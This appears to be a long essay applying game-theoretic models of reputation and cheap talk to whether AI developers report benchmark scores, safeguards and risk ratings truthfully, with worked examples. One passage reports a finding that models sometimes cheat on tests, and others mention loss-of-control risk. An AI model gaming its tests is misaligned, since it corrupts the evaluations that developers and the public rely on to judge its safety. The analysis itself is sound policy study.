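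| Firm delivers | Customer buys | Customer declines |
|---|---|---|
| High quality in a cheap period | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High quality in an expensive period | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low quality in any period | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Consider a firm for which high quality is cheap to deliver in 80% of periods and expensive in the rest. If it could commit in advance to an action for each kind of period, it would deliver high quality in the cheap periods, earning 1, and low quality in the expensive ones, earning 0, for an average of 0.8. A reputation for always delivering high quality may be worth only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the firm must then deliver it in expensive periods too. A firm with a reputation for honesty can tell customers when quality will be low.

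A firm may never get the chance to earn a reputation for honesty. If customers believe that only an opportunistic firm would promise high quality, they refuse to buy from any firm that promises it. An honest firm then gains nothing by making the promise, so it announces low quality every time, and so does an opportunistic firm. Both keep their word, customers learn nothing about which type they face, and the firm earns 0 however patient it is. Theorem 2 in the paper proves that low-payoff equilibria of this kind exist when the firm can always choose any of its actions.

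Theorem 1 shows that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do rules them out. Suppose that in 1% of periods the firm can deliver only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is present, and in another 1% it can deliver only low quality, perhaps because a worker is ill. An honest firm must now sometimes promise high quality, so customers can no longer treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. Customers who still refuse to buy must think the firm is fairly likely to break its word, so when it keeps its word, their belief that it is honest rises by more than a trivial amount. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start to believe the firm, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. If 80% of periods are cheap, a patient firm averages at least 0.778 in every equilibrium.

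These theorems concern announced actions, so they apply most directly to a developer's pledges, such as a promise to run certain tests before its next release. A report of test results instead describes something that has already happened. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their model to a similar case, in which the firm chooses its effort, privately observes the resulting quality and announces it. An honest firm announces the quality truthfully. If every level of effort can lead to every level of quality, a patient firm again secures nearly the payoff it could get by binding itself. If effort determines quality exactly, the equilibrium without trust exists again.

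AI development looks more like the favourable case, since careful work sometimes produces a model that fails its tests and careless work sometimes produces one that passes. The extension still assumes that later customers learn whether each past announcement was true, which is doubtful for claims about rare or catastrophic harm. It also guarantees the firm a payoff without guaranteeing that every report is accurate. An opportunistic firm does at least as well as an honest one, and may lie occasionally once customers trust it. Even honest reporting does not guarantee a safe model, because the honest firm in this extension still chooses its level of effort based on profit.

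### Where the audience's belief starts

The next table keeps the assumption that a strategic developer tells the truth 60% of the time, and varies the audience's prior that the developer is honest.

| Prior | After 1 confirmed report | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

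A confirmed report raises trust most when the audience is unsure whether the developer is honest. If the audience is almost certain the developer is dishonest, the developer must publish many true reports before people start to believe it, and if the audience is completely certain, no record will help. When the audience is already almost certain the developer is honest, another true report adds almost no trust, although a lie could still destroy the developer's reputation.

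The table holds the strategic developer's conduct fixed, so it understates the effect of a small prior. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a one-in-ten chance that a store is strong keeps competitors away for most of the game, even though they learn nothing about the store in that time. They stay away because they know this chance gives even an ordinary store a reason to act like a strong one.

The results of Fudenberg and colleagues also hold when no company is strictly an "honest type" but lying hurts firms, some more than others. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) studies an adviser who privately knows how much lying would trouble him. In a company, the harm from lying might come from employees who refuse to put their names to a false figure.

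A company may, however, become less honest when its employees and managers leave. Suppose that before each new report there is a 5% chance that new management has taken over, and that the audience gives new management a 0.5 probability of being honest. Under the 60% assumption, the audience's belief that the developer is honest then can't rise above about 0.94 before the next report, no matter how many earlier reports were confirmed. Old reports count for less than recent ones, and a change of leadership should make the audience less sure of a developer with a perfect record.

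### Reputations for a degree of honesty

In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) study a sender that can build a reputation for being mostly honest. In each period the truth is either favourable or unfavourable to the sender. For a developer, this might mean that its model is good or poor. The audience doesn't know whether the developer is strategic or a "behavioural" type that always calls a good model good but calls a poor one good with a fixed probability. The strategic developer wants every model adopted, while the audience wants to adopt only good ones. The audience learns the truth after each report. In the paper's main illustration, a quarter of the models are good, and the behavioural type misreports 20% of the poor ones.

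Accurate good news doesn't change the developer's reputation, because both types always publish good news when they have it. The audience learns about the developer's type only when a model is poor. Suppose the audience thinks the two types are equally likely and expects the strategic one to misreport a third of its poor models. If the developer admits that a model is poor, the audience's belief that it is the behavioural type rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but if the audience catches it in a lie, the belief falls only to 0.38, since the behavioural type sometimes lies too.

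By this reasoning, publishing impressive benchmark scores does little for a developer's reputation for honesty, even if the scores turn out to be accurate. Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating is better evidence of honesty, although keeping the old rating might have looked worse after the disclosures about its models' behaviour.

Mathevet and colleagues describe the equilibrium that is best for the strategic sender. When its reputation is extremely high, the sender lies about every poor model and the audience still believes it, because admitting that a model is poor would improve its reputation too little. In the main illustration, where the discount factor is 0.98, this happens only when its expected payoff is about 98% of the maximum. At middling reputations it lies some of the time, and the prospect of a better or worse reputation is enough to keep it from lying more. At low reputations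 that prospect is too weak, and the sender stays partly honest only because a discovered lie is punished with a lower future payoff than its reduced reputation alone would require. If the audience is certain that the sender is strategic, the game is an ordinary repeated game, and the outcome can be anything from uninformative reports to complete honesty.

In nearly all the paper's computations, including those for patient senders, the strategic sender lies more when its reputation is higher. Mathevet and colleagues prove that if this pattern holds for patient senders, even extreme patience does not bring full honesty. As the sender becomes more patient, its rate of lying about poor models approaches 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one-third, unless its reputation is very close to 0 or 1. This happens even if the type it imitates lies much less. A sender that could commit to a rate of lying in advance would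 also choose one-third, because the audience would stop believing its good news if it lied any more.

At that rate, a strategic developer is right only half the time when it calls a model good (0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3) = 0.5). An audience that knew it was dealing with such a developer would do just as well by declining every model. The audience benefits from listening only because the developer might be the more honest type.

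## What if nobody finds out whether the report was true?

In Sobel's model and the one Mathevet and colleagues study, the audience learns the truth after every report. People who rely on an AI developer's report may learn the truth years later or never. In the basic inequality for honest reporting, the chance of discovery, p, is fixed, and discovery proves that the developer lied. In practice, the evidence may be ambiguous, and the developer's report may determine whether any evidence appears.

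### When honest developers are sometimes wrong

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose private information about an asset is noisy. Because even an honest insider's announcements are sometimes wrong, the public cannot tell bad luck from dishonesty. An opportunist can therefore mislead investors repeatedly, and they never fully find out.

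Suppose the audience believes with probability 0.8 that a developer is honest. It expects 10% of an honest developer's reports to prove wrong, because tests are imperfect, and 50% of a strategic developer's reports to prove wrong. After one wrong report, the probability that the developer is honest falls to 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44. In Sobel's model it would fall to zero. If the next report proves correct, the probability rises to 0.44 × 0.9 ÷ (0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.5) = 0.59. Each wrong report divides the odds that the developer is honest by five, and each correct one multiplies them by 1.8, so three correct reports more than make up for a wrong one.

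A developer that was wrong half the time would still lose its reputation for honesty quickly. Five wrong reports and five correct ones would lower the audience's belief that it is honest from 0.8 to about 0.02. A developer that lies less often keeps its reputation much longer. Suppose strategic developers lie just often enough that 20% of their reports prove wrong, and the audience knows this. Ten reports, two of them wrong, then lower the belief only from 0.8 to 0.72. After fifty reports, ten of them wrong, it is still 0.30. At two models a year, with one such report for each, fifty reports would take 25 years.

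Noise also reduces how much reputation a developer can lose from a single report. If honest reports are wrong 10% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, the audience's belief that the developer is honest rises from 0.8 to 0.88 after a correct report and falls to 0.44 after a wrong one. If honest reports were wrong 30% of the time, it would rise to only 0.85 and fall to only 0.71. Better tests would therefore strengthen the incentive to report their results truthfully, because a wrong report would be harder to attribute to honest error.

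Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that models sometimes cheat on tests, so a developer may publish a wrong score by mistake. A developer that published a false score on purpose could also blame cheating by the model.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that rules restricting insiders' trading may be necessary where people cannot easily check whether insiders are telling the truth. Such rules reduce the gain from misleading people but don't change the chance that it is discovered. A rough equivalent for an AI developer might be a rule that the staff who set a model's risk rating earn nothing extra from its sales.

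### Why a reputation can wear away

The cautious liar's reputation fell, but slowly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, point out that the opportunist in Benabou and Laroque's model eventually reveals what he is. He may still never be fully found out, because the public's belief in his honesty can approach zero without ever reaching it. They prove that the same thing happens in a wide class of games.

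Their leading example can describe a developer that meets a new customer each period. The developer either tests its model carefully or cuts corners, while the customer decides how far to rely on the report. The table gives the developer's payoff first.

| | Customer relies heavily | Customer relies little |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

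Customers never see how carefully the developer tested, only whether its report held up. Suppose reports hold up 90% of the time after careful testing and 50% of the time after careless testing. In a single round, the developer cuts corners, the customer relies little on the report, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the game repeats and customers are sure the developer is strategic, even a very patient developer can average at most 2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.75. But if customers think there is a small chance that the developer is a committed type, which always tests carefully, then a theorem of Fudenberg and Levine (1992) implies that a patient enough strategic developer averages nearly 2 or more in every equilibrium.

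Cripps and colleagues ask how long this advantage lasts. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- Every outcome is possible whatever the developer does, so no single outcome settles which type it is.
- Given enough outcomes, customers could work out from their frequencies how a developer with fixed habits was behaving.
- Customers have only one best response to the committed type, and a strategic developer facing that response would do better in a single round by behaving differently.

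Under these assumptions, if the developer is strategic, then in every equilibrium customers' belief that it is the committed type converges to zero with probability 1.

To see why, suppose this belief settled at some positive level instead. Customers would have stopped learning from outcomes, which can happen only if they expect both types to behave alike. They would therefore rely heavily on the reports. But one bad outcome hardly changes a settled belief, so the strategic developer could cut corners with almost no damage to its reputation, and it would. Customers would then be wrong to expect both types to behave alike, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

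This argument depends on noise. If customers could see exactly how the developer had tested, a single lapse would expose it, and the fear of exposure could keep it careful indefinitely. A committed type that behaves partly at random has the same effect as noise. In Mathevet and colleagues' model, the strategic sender imitates a type that sometimes lies, and they accept that this sender will eventually lose its reputation for being trustworthy.

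The theorem is consistent with the earlier benefits because it concerns a later period. Fudenberg and Levine start from a given belief about the developer and show that a patient enough developer does well from the outset. The lower the belief, the more patience this takes. Cripps and colleagues hold the developer's patience fixed and let time pass until the belief has fallen too low for that patience to be enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the developer initially gives everything after the fiftieth report only about 0.5% of the total weight in its calculation, but customers who arrive after that report are affected only by what happens then. Cripps and colleagues also point out that an observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and so can't assume that it is still in its early, well-behaved phase.

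They suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing doubt about what type the company is. New management can do this. Turnover limits how much trust a developer can build, as the earlier calculation showed, but it also stops customers from becoming certain that the company is strategic, so a reputation for honesty remains worth rebuilding after a bad run.

The second assumption fails for some of a developer's claims, because outcomes look the same whether or not the report was true. A reputation for honesty can then last indefinitely without restraining the developer.

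### Advice that prevents its own test

Sometimes a report's own advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, describe an adviser who tells an investor not to back a start-up. If the start-up gets no money, the investor never learns whether it would have made a profit, and so can't tell whether the advice was good.

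In their model, an expert receives a signal about whether a project is good or bad. The probability that the signal is right depends on the expert's ability, which not even the expert knows. The expert cares only about its reputation for ability. The audience hears the report, updates its belief about the project and acts. In the simplest version, the project's true quality becomes known only if the audience's belief that the project is good remains above some threshold after the report.

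Suppose the audience tries a project only if it thinks the project has more than a 25% chance of being good. This project starts with a 45% chance, and the expert has a strong reputation, so the audience expects the expert's signals to be right 80% of the time. If the audience believes the expert, a bad report lowers the project's perceived chance of being good to 17%. Nobody tries the project, so the audience continues to think there is an 83% chance that the report was right. A good report leads to a trial, but an expert who has seen a good signal expects only a 77% chance that the trial will prove the report right. The expert therefore does better by calling the project bad. The audience can foresee this and stops believing the expert's bad reports, so in equilibrium this expert can't communicate anything.

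Suppose instead that the expert has a weaker reputation, and the audience expects their signals to be right 60% of the time. A bad report lowers the audience's belief that the project is good only to 0.35, so the truth comes out whatever the expert says. After a good signal, this expert thinks the project is good with probability 0.55 and does best by saying so. The audience can therefore believe this expert but not the one with the stronger reputation. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. In the simple version, it arises only when the project is more likely bad than good beforehand and the threshold is below one-half.

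The stronger expert's honesty depends on feedback. If the truth always comes out, this expert can report truthfully in equilibrium at any prior from 0.2 to 0.8. If the truth comes out only after a good report, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.8. If it never comes out, the expert can do so only at a prior of exactly 0.5, because at any other prior the expert gains by agreeing with what the audience already thinks. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) had found that experts communicate less when their audience gets no feedback. Camara and Dupuis show that more precise feedback widens the range of honest reporting even when the expert can influence how much feedback there will be. They also show that when experts privately know how able they are, the able ones always tell the truth in the most informative equilibrium, and only the less able ones distort their reports.

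An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to release a model. If it reports that a model is too dangerous to release and withholds it, it removes most of the evidence about whether the danger was real. The developer could be exaggerating the danger to make the model sound powerful, which investors may like, and outsiders would struggle to show this. An honest developer can't show that it prevented anything either.

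If a developer calls an unsafe model safe and releases it to millions of people, any failure that ordinary use brings out will probably become public. Fear for its reputation should therefore do more to deter a developer from falsely calling a released model safe than from falsely calling a withheld one dangerous. But if the model is released behind strong safeguards, customers never see the abilities that the safeguards block, so claims about those abilities stay untested. And if only a few trusted partners get the model, as in the first release of GPT-5.6, they may not be free to publish the evidence they find.

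Concern for reputation might make developers too cautious. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who recommends either a safe option, which produces no evidence and leaves the expert's reputation for ability unchanged, or a risky one, which may succeed or fail in public. If the expert would gain s in reputation from a success and lose f from a failure, they recommend the risky option only when they think its chance of success is at least f/(s + f). With s = 1 and f = 4, that is 0.8. If a more eminent expert would lose 9 from a failure and still gain only 1 from a success, the required chance rises to 0.9. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the required chance rises with reputation whenever the loss from failure grows fast enough compared with the gain from success.

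Financial incentives have the opposite effect. In their model, a bonus b paid only for success lowers the required chance to f/(s + b + f), which is 0.4 when s = 1, f = 4 and b = 5. The effect is stronger for a developer, which starts earning as soon as it releases a model, before anyone knows whether the model is safe. If the release itself earns r, the required chance becomes (f − r)/(s + f), which reaches zero once r equals f. A salaried adviser can protect a reputation by recommending inaction, but a developer that has spent heavily on training a model can seldom afford to do that for long, so false alarms are probably the lesser worry.

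Competition can bring back some of the missing evidence. Camara and Dupuis add a second expert who reports at the same time. If one expert alone could have prevented the trial that would reveal the truth, a truthful rival makes honesty easier, because an expert with a good signal expects the rival to have one too and to recommend the trial. If neither expert alone could have prevented the trial, a rival can make honesty harder, because two bad reports together might prevent it. If one AI company withholds a model and another releases one of similar ability, people's experience with the released model is some evidence about the withheld one.

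### How soon could anyone learn the truth?

Far more evidence will eventually appear about some of developers' claims than about others. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and times are measured from the model's release.

| Claim | Who could learn the truth | How | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Anyone who can use the model and pay for the run | Run the same problems again | Days |
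| Score on a private benchmark | Whoever holds the problems | Run them again on the version the developer tested, or build a similar test | Weeks or months; never, if that version stays private |
| Strength of safeguards | Outside testers, and people who want to misuse the model | Try to get past them | Hours if they are weak; no fixed date if they are strong |
| Absence of a dangerous ability | Specialists who can use the model without its safeguards | Try hard to draw the ability out | Months; often never |
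| Low risk of loss of control | Perhaps nobody | Study incidents and near misses, or wait for a catastrophe | Years; perhaps never |

Outsiders can soon expose a false score on a public benchmark if the developer tested the version it sells and disclosed its settings. If they build a test similar to a private benchmark and get a lower score, the developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that the two tests differ.

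One successful attack refutes the claim that nobody can get past a developer's safeguards, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed. Some of the people best placed to find a working attack are criminals, who have good reason to keep it secret. The developer might notice them in its own records and would then have to decide whether to tell anyone.

When a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, someone may find that ability a year later by prompting the model better. That would prove the report wrong but not dishonest, so the evidence on such a claim is both scarce and subject to the noise that Benabou and Laroque describe.

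Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% yearly risk of this, and readers think it equally likely that the true figure is 2%. The chance of ten years without a loss of control is 99% if the report is right and 82% if the risk is 2%. Ten such years therefore raise readers' belief in the report only from 0.5 to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.82) = 0.55. Lesser incidents, like those that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating, can happen sooner, but readers then have to judge how much they can infer about a much larger risk from a model's minor misconduct.

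A developer may gain the most from a false report in the lower rows of the table, because a finding of serious danger can delay or prevent a release, while a low benchmark score usually just makes the model less attractive. So p is often smallest where the developer has the most to gain from misreporting.

### Comparing reports with one another

If nobody learns the truth, the audience can still compare different people's answers to the same question. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, study a panel of named experts who each answer one yes-or-no question. Every expert has a conflict of interest that favours one of the two answers, and wants a reputation for ability. After the experts report, an auditor who knows their conflicts either publishes nothing about them, names each expert's conflict, or publishes only how many experts have a conflict favouring each answer.

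In the main version of Lukyanov and Salakhov's model, the truth eventually comes out, but they also consider a version in which it never does. They start from a panel whose members all report whatever suits their interests, and ask whether experts begin to gain in reputation when a few of them follow the evidence instead. Experts do gain if the auditor publishes only the number of conflicts, but to a first approximation they gain nothing if the auditor keeps the conflicts secret or names them all.

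For example, suppose three of five experts have ties that favour "safe" and two have ties that favour "dangerous". If three report "safe" and two report "dangerous", they may all have followed their interests. If only two report "safe", at least one expert must have gone against a tie, and in this model experts do that only when the evidence supports the other answer. The audience doesn't know which expert it was, so it has to reconsider whether each of the other reports reflects evidence or interest. If the list of conflicts were secret, the audience couldn't make this comparison.

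This effect is zero with one expert. With two, it is an eighth of the incentive that experts would have if their conflicts were secret but the truth came out. That share rises to about 38% with five experts and 55% with ten, and it approaches 75% as the panel grows. These figures describe only the first small step away from a panel in which nobody follows the evidence. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not show that honest reporting would be an equilibrium if the truth never came out.

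The method also works poorly for AI developers' reports on their own models. Everybody knows that each developer nearly always has an interest in calling its own model safe, and Lukyanov and Salakhov warn that publishing a count cannot restore anonymity if outsiders can already work out every expert's conflict. If four developers each call their own model safe, their agreement is weak evidence. It would be weak even if none of them were biased, if all four had used the same flawed test. A panel with ties to several rival developers and to their critics, all assessing a single model, would be closer to the one in the paper. Its members would need to examine the model themselves, which they could do before release only with the developer's permission.

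## Can the wish to look good make reports less truthful?

A wish to look able, like that of Camara and Dupuis's experts, can distort reports even when the truth always comes out.

Whether the wish to look good makes reports less truthful depends largely on whether a developer wants to look honest, competent (having accurate tests) or unbiased (having no favourite answer). Honesty and competence are separate, since a developer may honestly report poor tests or lie about good ones. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models AI systems that tell users how confident they are, also separates honesty from ability. A report that everyone later sees to be true should not damage a reputation for honesty. But a surprising result can make a developer's tests look unreliable before the truth is known, and a convenient one can make the developer look biased even afterwards.

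### Looking competent

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who cares only about seeming well informed, not about what anyone does with the advice. The expert receives a private signal and reports on it. An evaluator later learns the truth and judges the expert's ability by comparing it with the report.

In the simplest version, a developer's test has two results, "safe" and "unsafe". If the developer's ability is t, a number between 0 and 1, the result is right with probability (1 + t)/2. The test is a coin toss at t = 0 and never wrong at t = 1. Neither side knows t, but both expect it to be E on average, so both expect the result to be right with probability (1 + E)/2. Before the test, both think the model is safe with probability q.

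Suppose the audience expects truthful reports. A report that proves right then raises its opinion of the developer's ability, and a report that proves wrong lowers it. The rise and the fall are the same size whether the report was "safe" or "unsafe", so the developer does best by reporting whichever answer it thinks more likely to prove right. After an "unsafe" result, it thinks the model is safe with probability

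q(1 − E) ÷ [q(1 − E) + (1 − q)(1 + E)]

It will report "unsafe" only if this is no more than one-half, which requires q(1 − E) ≤ (1 − q)(1 + E), or q ≤ (1 + E)/2. The same reasoning for a "safe" result gives q ≥ (1 − E)/2. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium only if

(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

In other words, the test must be at least as reliable as the guess people would make without it.

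With E = 0.4, the test is right 70% of the time, and q must lie between 0.3 and 0.7 for the developer to report truthfully. Suppose q is 0.8, meaning the audience is 80% sure that the model is safe. A developer whose test result is "unsafe" still thinks the model is probably safe, with probability 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, so it reports "safe". If half of all developers have tests that are right 90% of the time and the other half have worthless ones, this lie gives the developer an expected reputation (the audience's probability that its tests are the good kind) of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for telling the truth.

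An audience that understands this learns nothing from the report. Outside the range, babbling is the only equilibrium. The audience loses some useful information as a result. In the earlier example, the audience adopts a model only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the model is safe. With a prior of 0.8, it adopts without any report and gains 0.40 on average. If reports were truthful, it would decline after "unsafe" and gain 0.44 on average.

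Inside the range, truth-telling is possible but not assured. At a prior of 0.6 there are three equilibria: the developer always tells the truth, it sends reports that carry no information about its results, or it admits an "unsafe" result only two-thirds of the time.

Better tests widen the range of priors at which the developer can be truthful. If E is 0.8, the range is 0.1 to 0.9, but if E is 0.1, it is only 0.45 to 0.55. A wish to look competent should therefore do little harm to reports of programming ability, which developers can measure well. It is more dangerous for judgements about catastrophic risk, where tests are weak and many readers have already made up their minds.

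### Shading a result on a finer scale

Most tests have more than two possible results. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when results vary continuously and carry some information about ability, full truth-telling is impossible for almost any combination of prior and reputational payoff. In the exceptional cases, an arbitrarily small change in the prior and payoff can make it impossible, while in all other cases a small enough change will not make it possible.

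When a test has only two possible results, a developer can lie only by reporting the opposite of what it found, and it may not be tempted to go that far. On a continuous scale, it can shade the figure slightly. It will then report honestly only if the slightest shading, up or down, would gain it nothing at every possible result, which happens only by coincidence. This is the case when a test is either exactly right or pure noise, because then only the figure the developer saw has any chance of matching the truth. It is also the case when nobody has any prior leaning on the question.

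In their main examples, the developer shifts its report towards what the audience already expects. Suppose the audience expects a model to complete 60% of a set of tasks, and the developer's private test gives 80%. If the test and the audience's expectation deserve equal weight, the developer's best estimate is 70%. When errors follow a normal distribution and the audience takes every reported result at face value, the developer does best by claiming that its test gave 70%. The audience then averages that with its own 60% and arrives at 65%, below the developer's best estimate.

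A rational audience would not keep making this mistake. In equilibrium, the developer gives a coarser report. In the normal case, it may say only whether the result was above or below expectations. The audience's beliefs are then right on average but less precise than the developer's. Crawford and Sobel's biased sender also reports only a range, but because of a conflict of interest over the audience's decision, which is absent here.

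These results assume that the developer doesn't know how good its tests are. A developer that does know may want to exaggerate, because people with accurate information hold extreme views more often. In the earlier case, half of developers have tests that are right 90% of the time, and the prior probability that the model is safe is 0.8. After an "unsafe" result, a developer that knows its tests are good puts that probability at only 0.31, so it reports the result. An unexpected "unsafe" report therefore suggests good tests, and developers with worthless tests sometimes make one too. The audience learns something in this equilibrium, whereas it learned nothing when developers didn't know how good their tests were. AI developers probably know more than outsiders about the quality of their tests, so babbling is too pessimistic a prediction for them.

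A company's verdict usually comes from a team, and Lukyanov and Salakhov cite earlier work showing that committees concerned about their reputations may present a united front. A single risk rating in a system card could therefore conceal disagreement among the people who set it.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that rivalry between experts makes no difference to how truthful their reports are if their errors are independent. Their proof does not cover a market in which the expert with the best reputation takes all the business. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a similar case in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. A judge must choose between two speakers. One knows the truth, which is a number between −1 and 1, and the other knows nothing. The judge has rough evidence that rules out numbers too far from the truth. If it rules out one speaker's claim, she picks the other speaker. If it rules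 out neither, the two speakers are equally credible, and in the judge's best equilibrium she picks the one with the more extreme claim. A safe, middling claim then has no advantage, so the informed speaker tells the truth. If she tossed a coin instead, the informed speaker would again have an incentive to say what she expects. The result requires two speakers answering the same question, whereas AI developers mostly describe their own models.

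### A test with coloured balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the two-signal theory in a laboratory. The experiment used balls with a coloured shell around a hidden core, which could be a different colour. The core stood for the truth and the shell for the reporter's signal. A computer drew each ball from one of two equally likely urns. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while the shell's colour revealed nothing about the core in the uninformative urn.

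A reporter saw the shell and announced a colour. An evaluator then saw the announcement and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was accurate. Reporters had to announce a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange one blue, and they chose whether to do so before seeing the shell.

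Either 60% or 80% of the cores were blue. After an orange shell, the chance of a blue core was 33% with the 60% prior and 57% with the 80% prior. So truth-telling is an equilibrium with the 60% prior, but with the 80% prior the reporter should always say "blue".

The 94 participants each played 64 rounds in four blocks, and the main results come from the second block at each prior, when they had some experience. Reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with the 60% prior and 37% with the 80% prior. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest, and reporters lied often even where honesty would have paid slightly better. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported at both priors and 30% were mostly truthful at both, while only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

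Evaluators overestimated reporters' truthfulness when the prior was 80%. Meloso and colleagues inferred from the evaluators' estimates how truthful the evaluators thought reporters were. With the 80% prior, the median was 65%, when the real figure was 37%. With the 60% prior, it was 50%, which was about right. The evaluators seem to have mistaken accuracy for truthfulness. When most cores are blue, someone who always says "blue" is usually right, and so looks honest. At the 80% prior, evaluators therefore judged a wrong "blue" too harshly. They put the chance that the reporter had had the informative urn at 30%, when 44% would have been correct. This mistake reduced the profit from lying but didn't eliminate it.

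Other participants faced computerised evaluators. When the computer treated every report as truthful, the share of truthful plans rose to about two-thirds with the 60% prior and did not change significantly with the 80% prior. When the computer instead started with no firm estimate and learned from experience, reporters behaved much as they did with human evaluators. Both trust and uncertainty affected truthfulness. If the evaluator doubts the report, the reporter gets little credit for being correct and has less reason to be truthful.

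An audience that checks only whether a developer's past safety verdicts were right could make the same mistake as these evaluators. If nearly all models so far have been safe enough, a developer that always says "safe" will have an excellent record.

### Looking unbiased

Morris considers an adviser who wants exactly what the audience wants and still lies. The audience thinks she may be biased towards one answer, so she may avoid that answer, even when it is true, so that people will listen to her next time.

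Suppose the audience thinks a developer is equally likely to be unbiased or to be a promoter who always wants people to think the model is safe. Safe and unsafe models are equally common, the test is right three times in four, and the audience learns after each report whether the model was safe. If the promoter always says "safe" and the unbiased developer always tells the truth, the audience's belief that the developer is unbiased changes from 0.5 as follows.

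| Report | Report proves right | Report proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| "Unsafe" | 1 | 1 |

A developer that says "safe" loses some of its reputation even when it is right, because a promoter would have said the same, while saying "unsafe" clears it of suspicion even when it is wrong. This problem does not arise in Sobel's model, because the enemy there has no favourite answer.

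An unbiased developer with a "safe" result must weigh the harm of misleading the audience now, by reporting "unsafe", against the benefit of being believed later. Morris's formulas imply that, in a game with two reports and a promoter who cares equally about both, the unbiased developer cannot always tell the truth if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first report conveys nothing. The more often unbiased developers say "unsafe" against their own evidence to stand apart from promoters, the less informative that report becomes, and promoters start saying "unsafe" too, until both groups report alike.

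The harm from wanting to look good falls on decisions that are minor compared with later ones. Reputation may also do enough good to outweigh this harm, because it can restrain promoters and help the audience identify them. When unbiased advisers still tell the truth, the audience can only gain from tracking who said what.

The theory predicts that a developer suspected of hype will understate its results. It might play down a real improvement in safety, or dwell on a flaw it considers trivial. Admitting a weakness is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than the earlier sections suggested, because some admissions may be meant to make the developer look candid. In practice, lost sales should limit understatement, and an admission that delays a profitable release still deserves credit.

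A developer suspected of exaggerating danger instead has a reason to tone down a true warning, especially about a moderate danger, so that people will believe it when it warns of a grave one. This seems the worse of the two distortions, because people might then take too few precautions.

Real audiences include some people who suspect developers of playing down risks and others who suspect them of exaggerating. Morris notes that if an adviser might be biased in either direction, and only two reports are possible, these suspicions balance and an unbiased adviser can tell the truth. With a finer scale, reports would bunch in the middle. A verdict of "moderate risk" would then reveal little, because a developer would choose it to avoid looking like either a promoter or an alarmist.

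*Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2017) found strong evidence, in an experiment with 80 students, that advisers mislead people in order to seem unbiased. A "consultant" knew which of two projects, A or B, was good and recommended one to a "client", who could also take an outside option that paid the consultant nothing. When clients knew that the consultant would earn $8 from either project, consultants wrongly recommended B only 10% of the time. In another treatment, half the consultants earned $10 from A and $5 from B, and clients could not tell which ones. Consultants who still earned $8 from either project then recommended B 51% of the time when A was better, although they had no bias towards either project. Clients did not discount these recommendations enough.

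The same experiment showed how an audience's existing preference can distort advice. When a good A was worth twice as much to the client as a good B, consultants with no bias recommended A in 62% of the cases where B was the good project. They made the opposite error only 3% of the time.

Wanting to look honest can make people less truthful if their audience judges honesty by whether it likes what it hears. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), some senders earned more if readers rated their messages as truthful. Across 249 senders, this incentive raised the share of false messages on political questions by 7.3 percentage points. Senders with the incentive lied more often when the falsehood suited the reader's party, while those without it did not. The reward depended on how truthful a message seemed, rather than on a later outcome showing that it was true.

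### Adding a stake in the decision

Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert gains nothing from the audience's decision, and Morris's unbiased adviser wants what is best for the audience. An AI developer usually earns money when people adopt its model. This financial interest can worsen or offset the distortion, depending on what the audience already believed about the model.

This example uses the developer that doesn't know whether its tests are right 90% of the time or worthless. Its reputation is worth 0 to it if the audience is certain that the tests are worthless and 100 if the audience is certain that they are good. The example assumes that only a "safe" report would persuade the audience to adopt the model, and that the truth comes out either way. At a prior of 0.6, a developer with an "unsafe" result expects a reputation worth 46 if it tells the truth and 35 if it lies. The unrounded difference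 is about 10, so the developer tells the truth if adoption is worth less than that on the same scale. The table repeats this calculation for other priors and checks that a developer with a "safe" result would report it.

| Audience's prior that the model is safe | Value of adoption at which the developer is truthful |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 to 38 |
| 0.4 | up to 26 |
| 0.6 | up to 10 |
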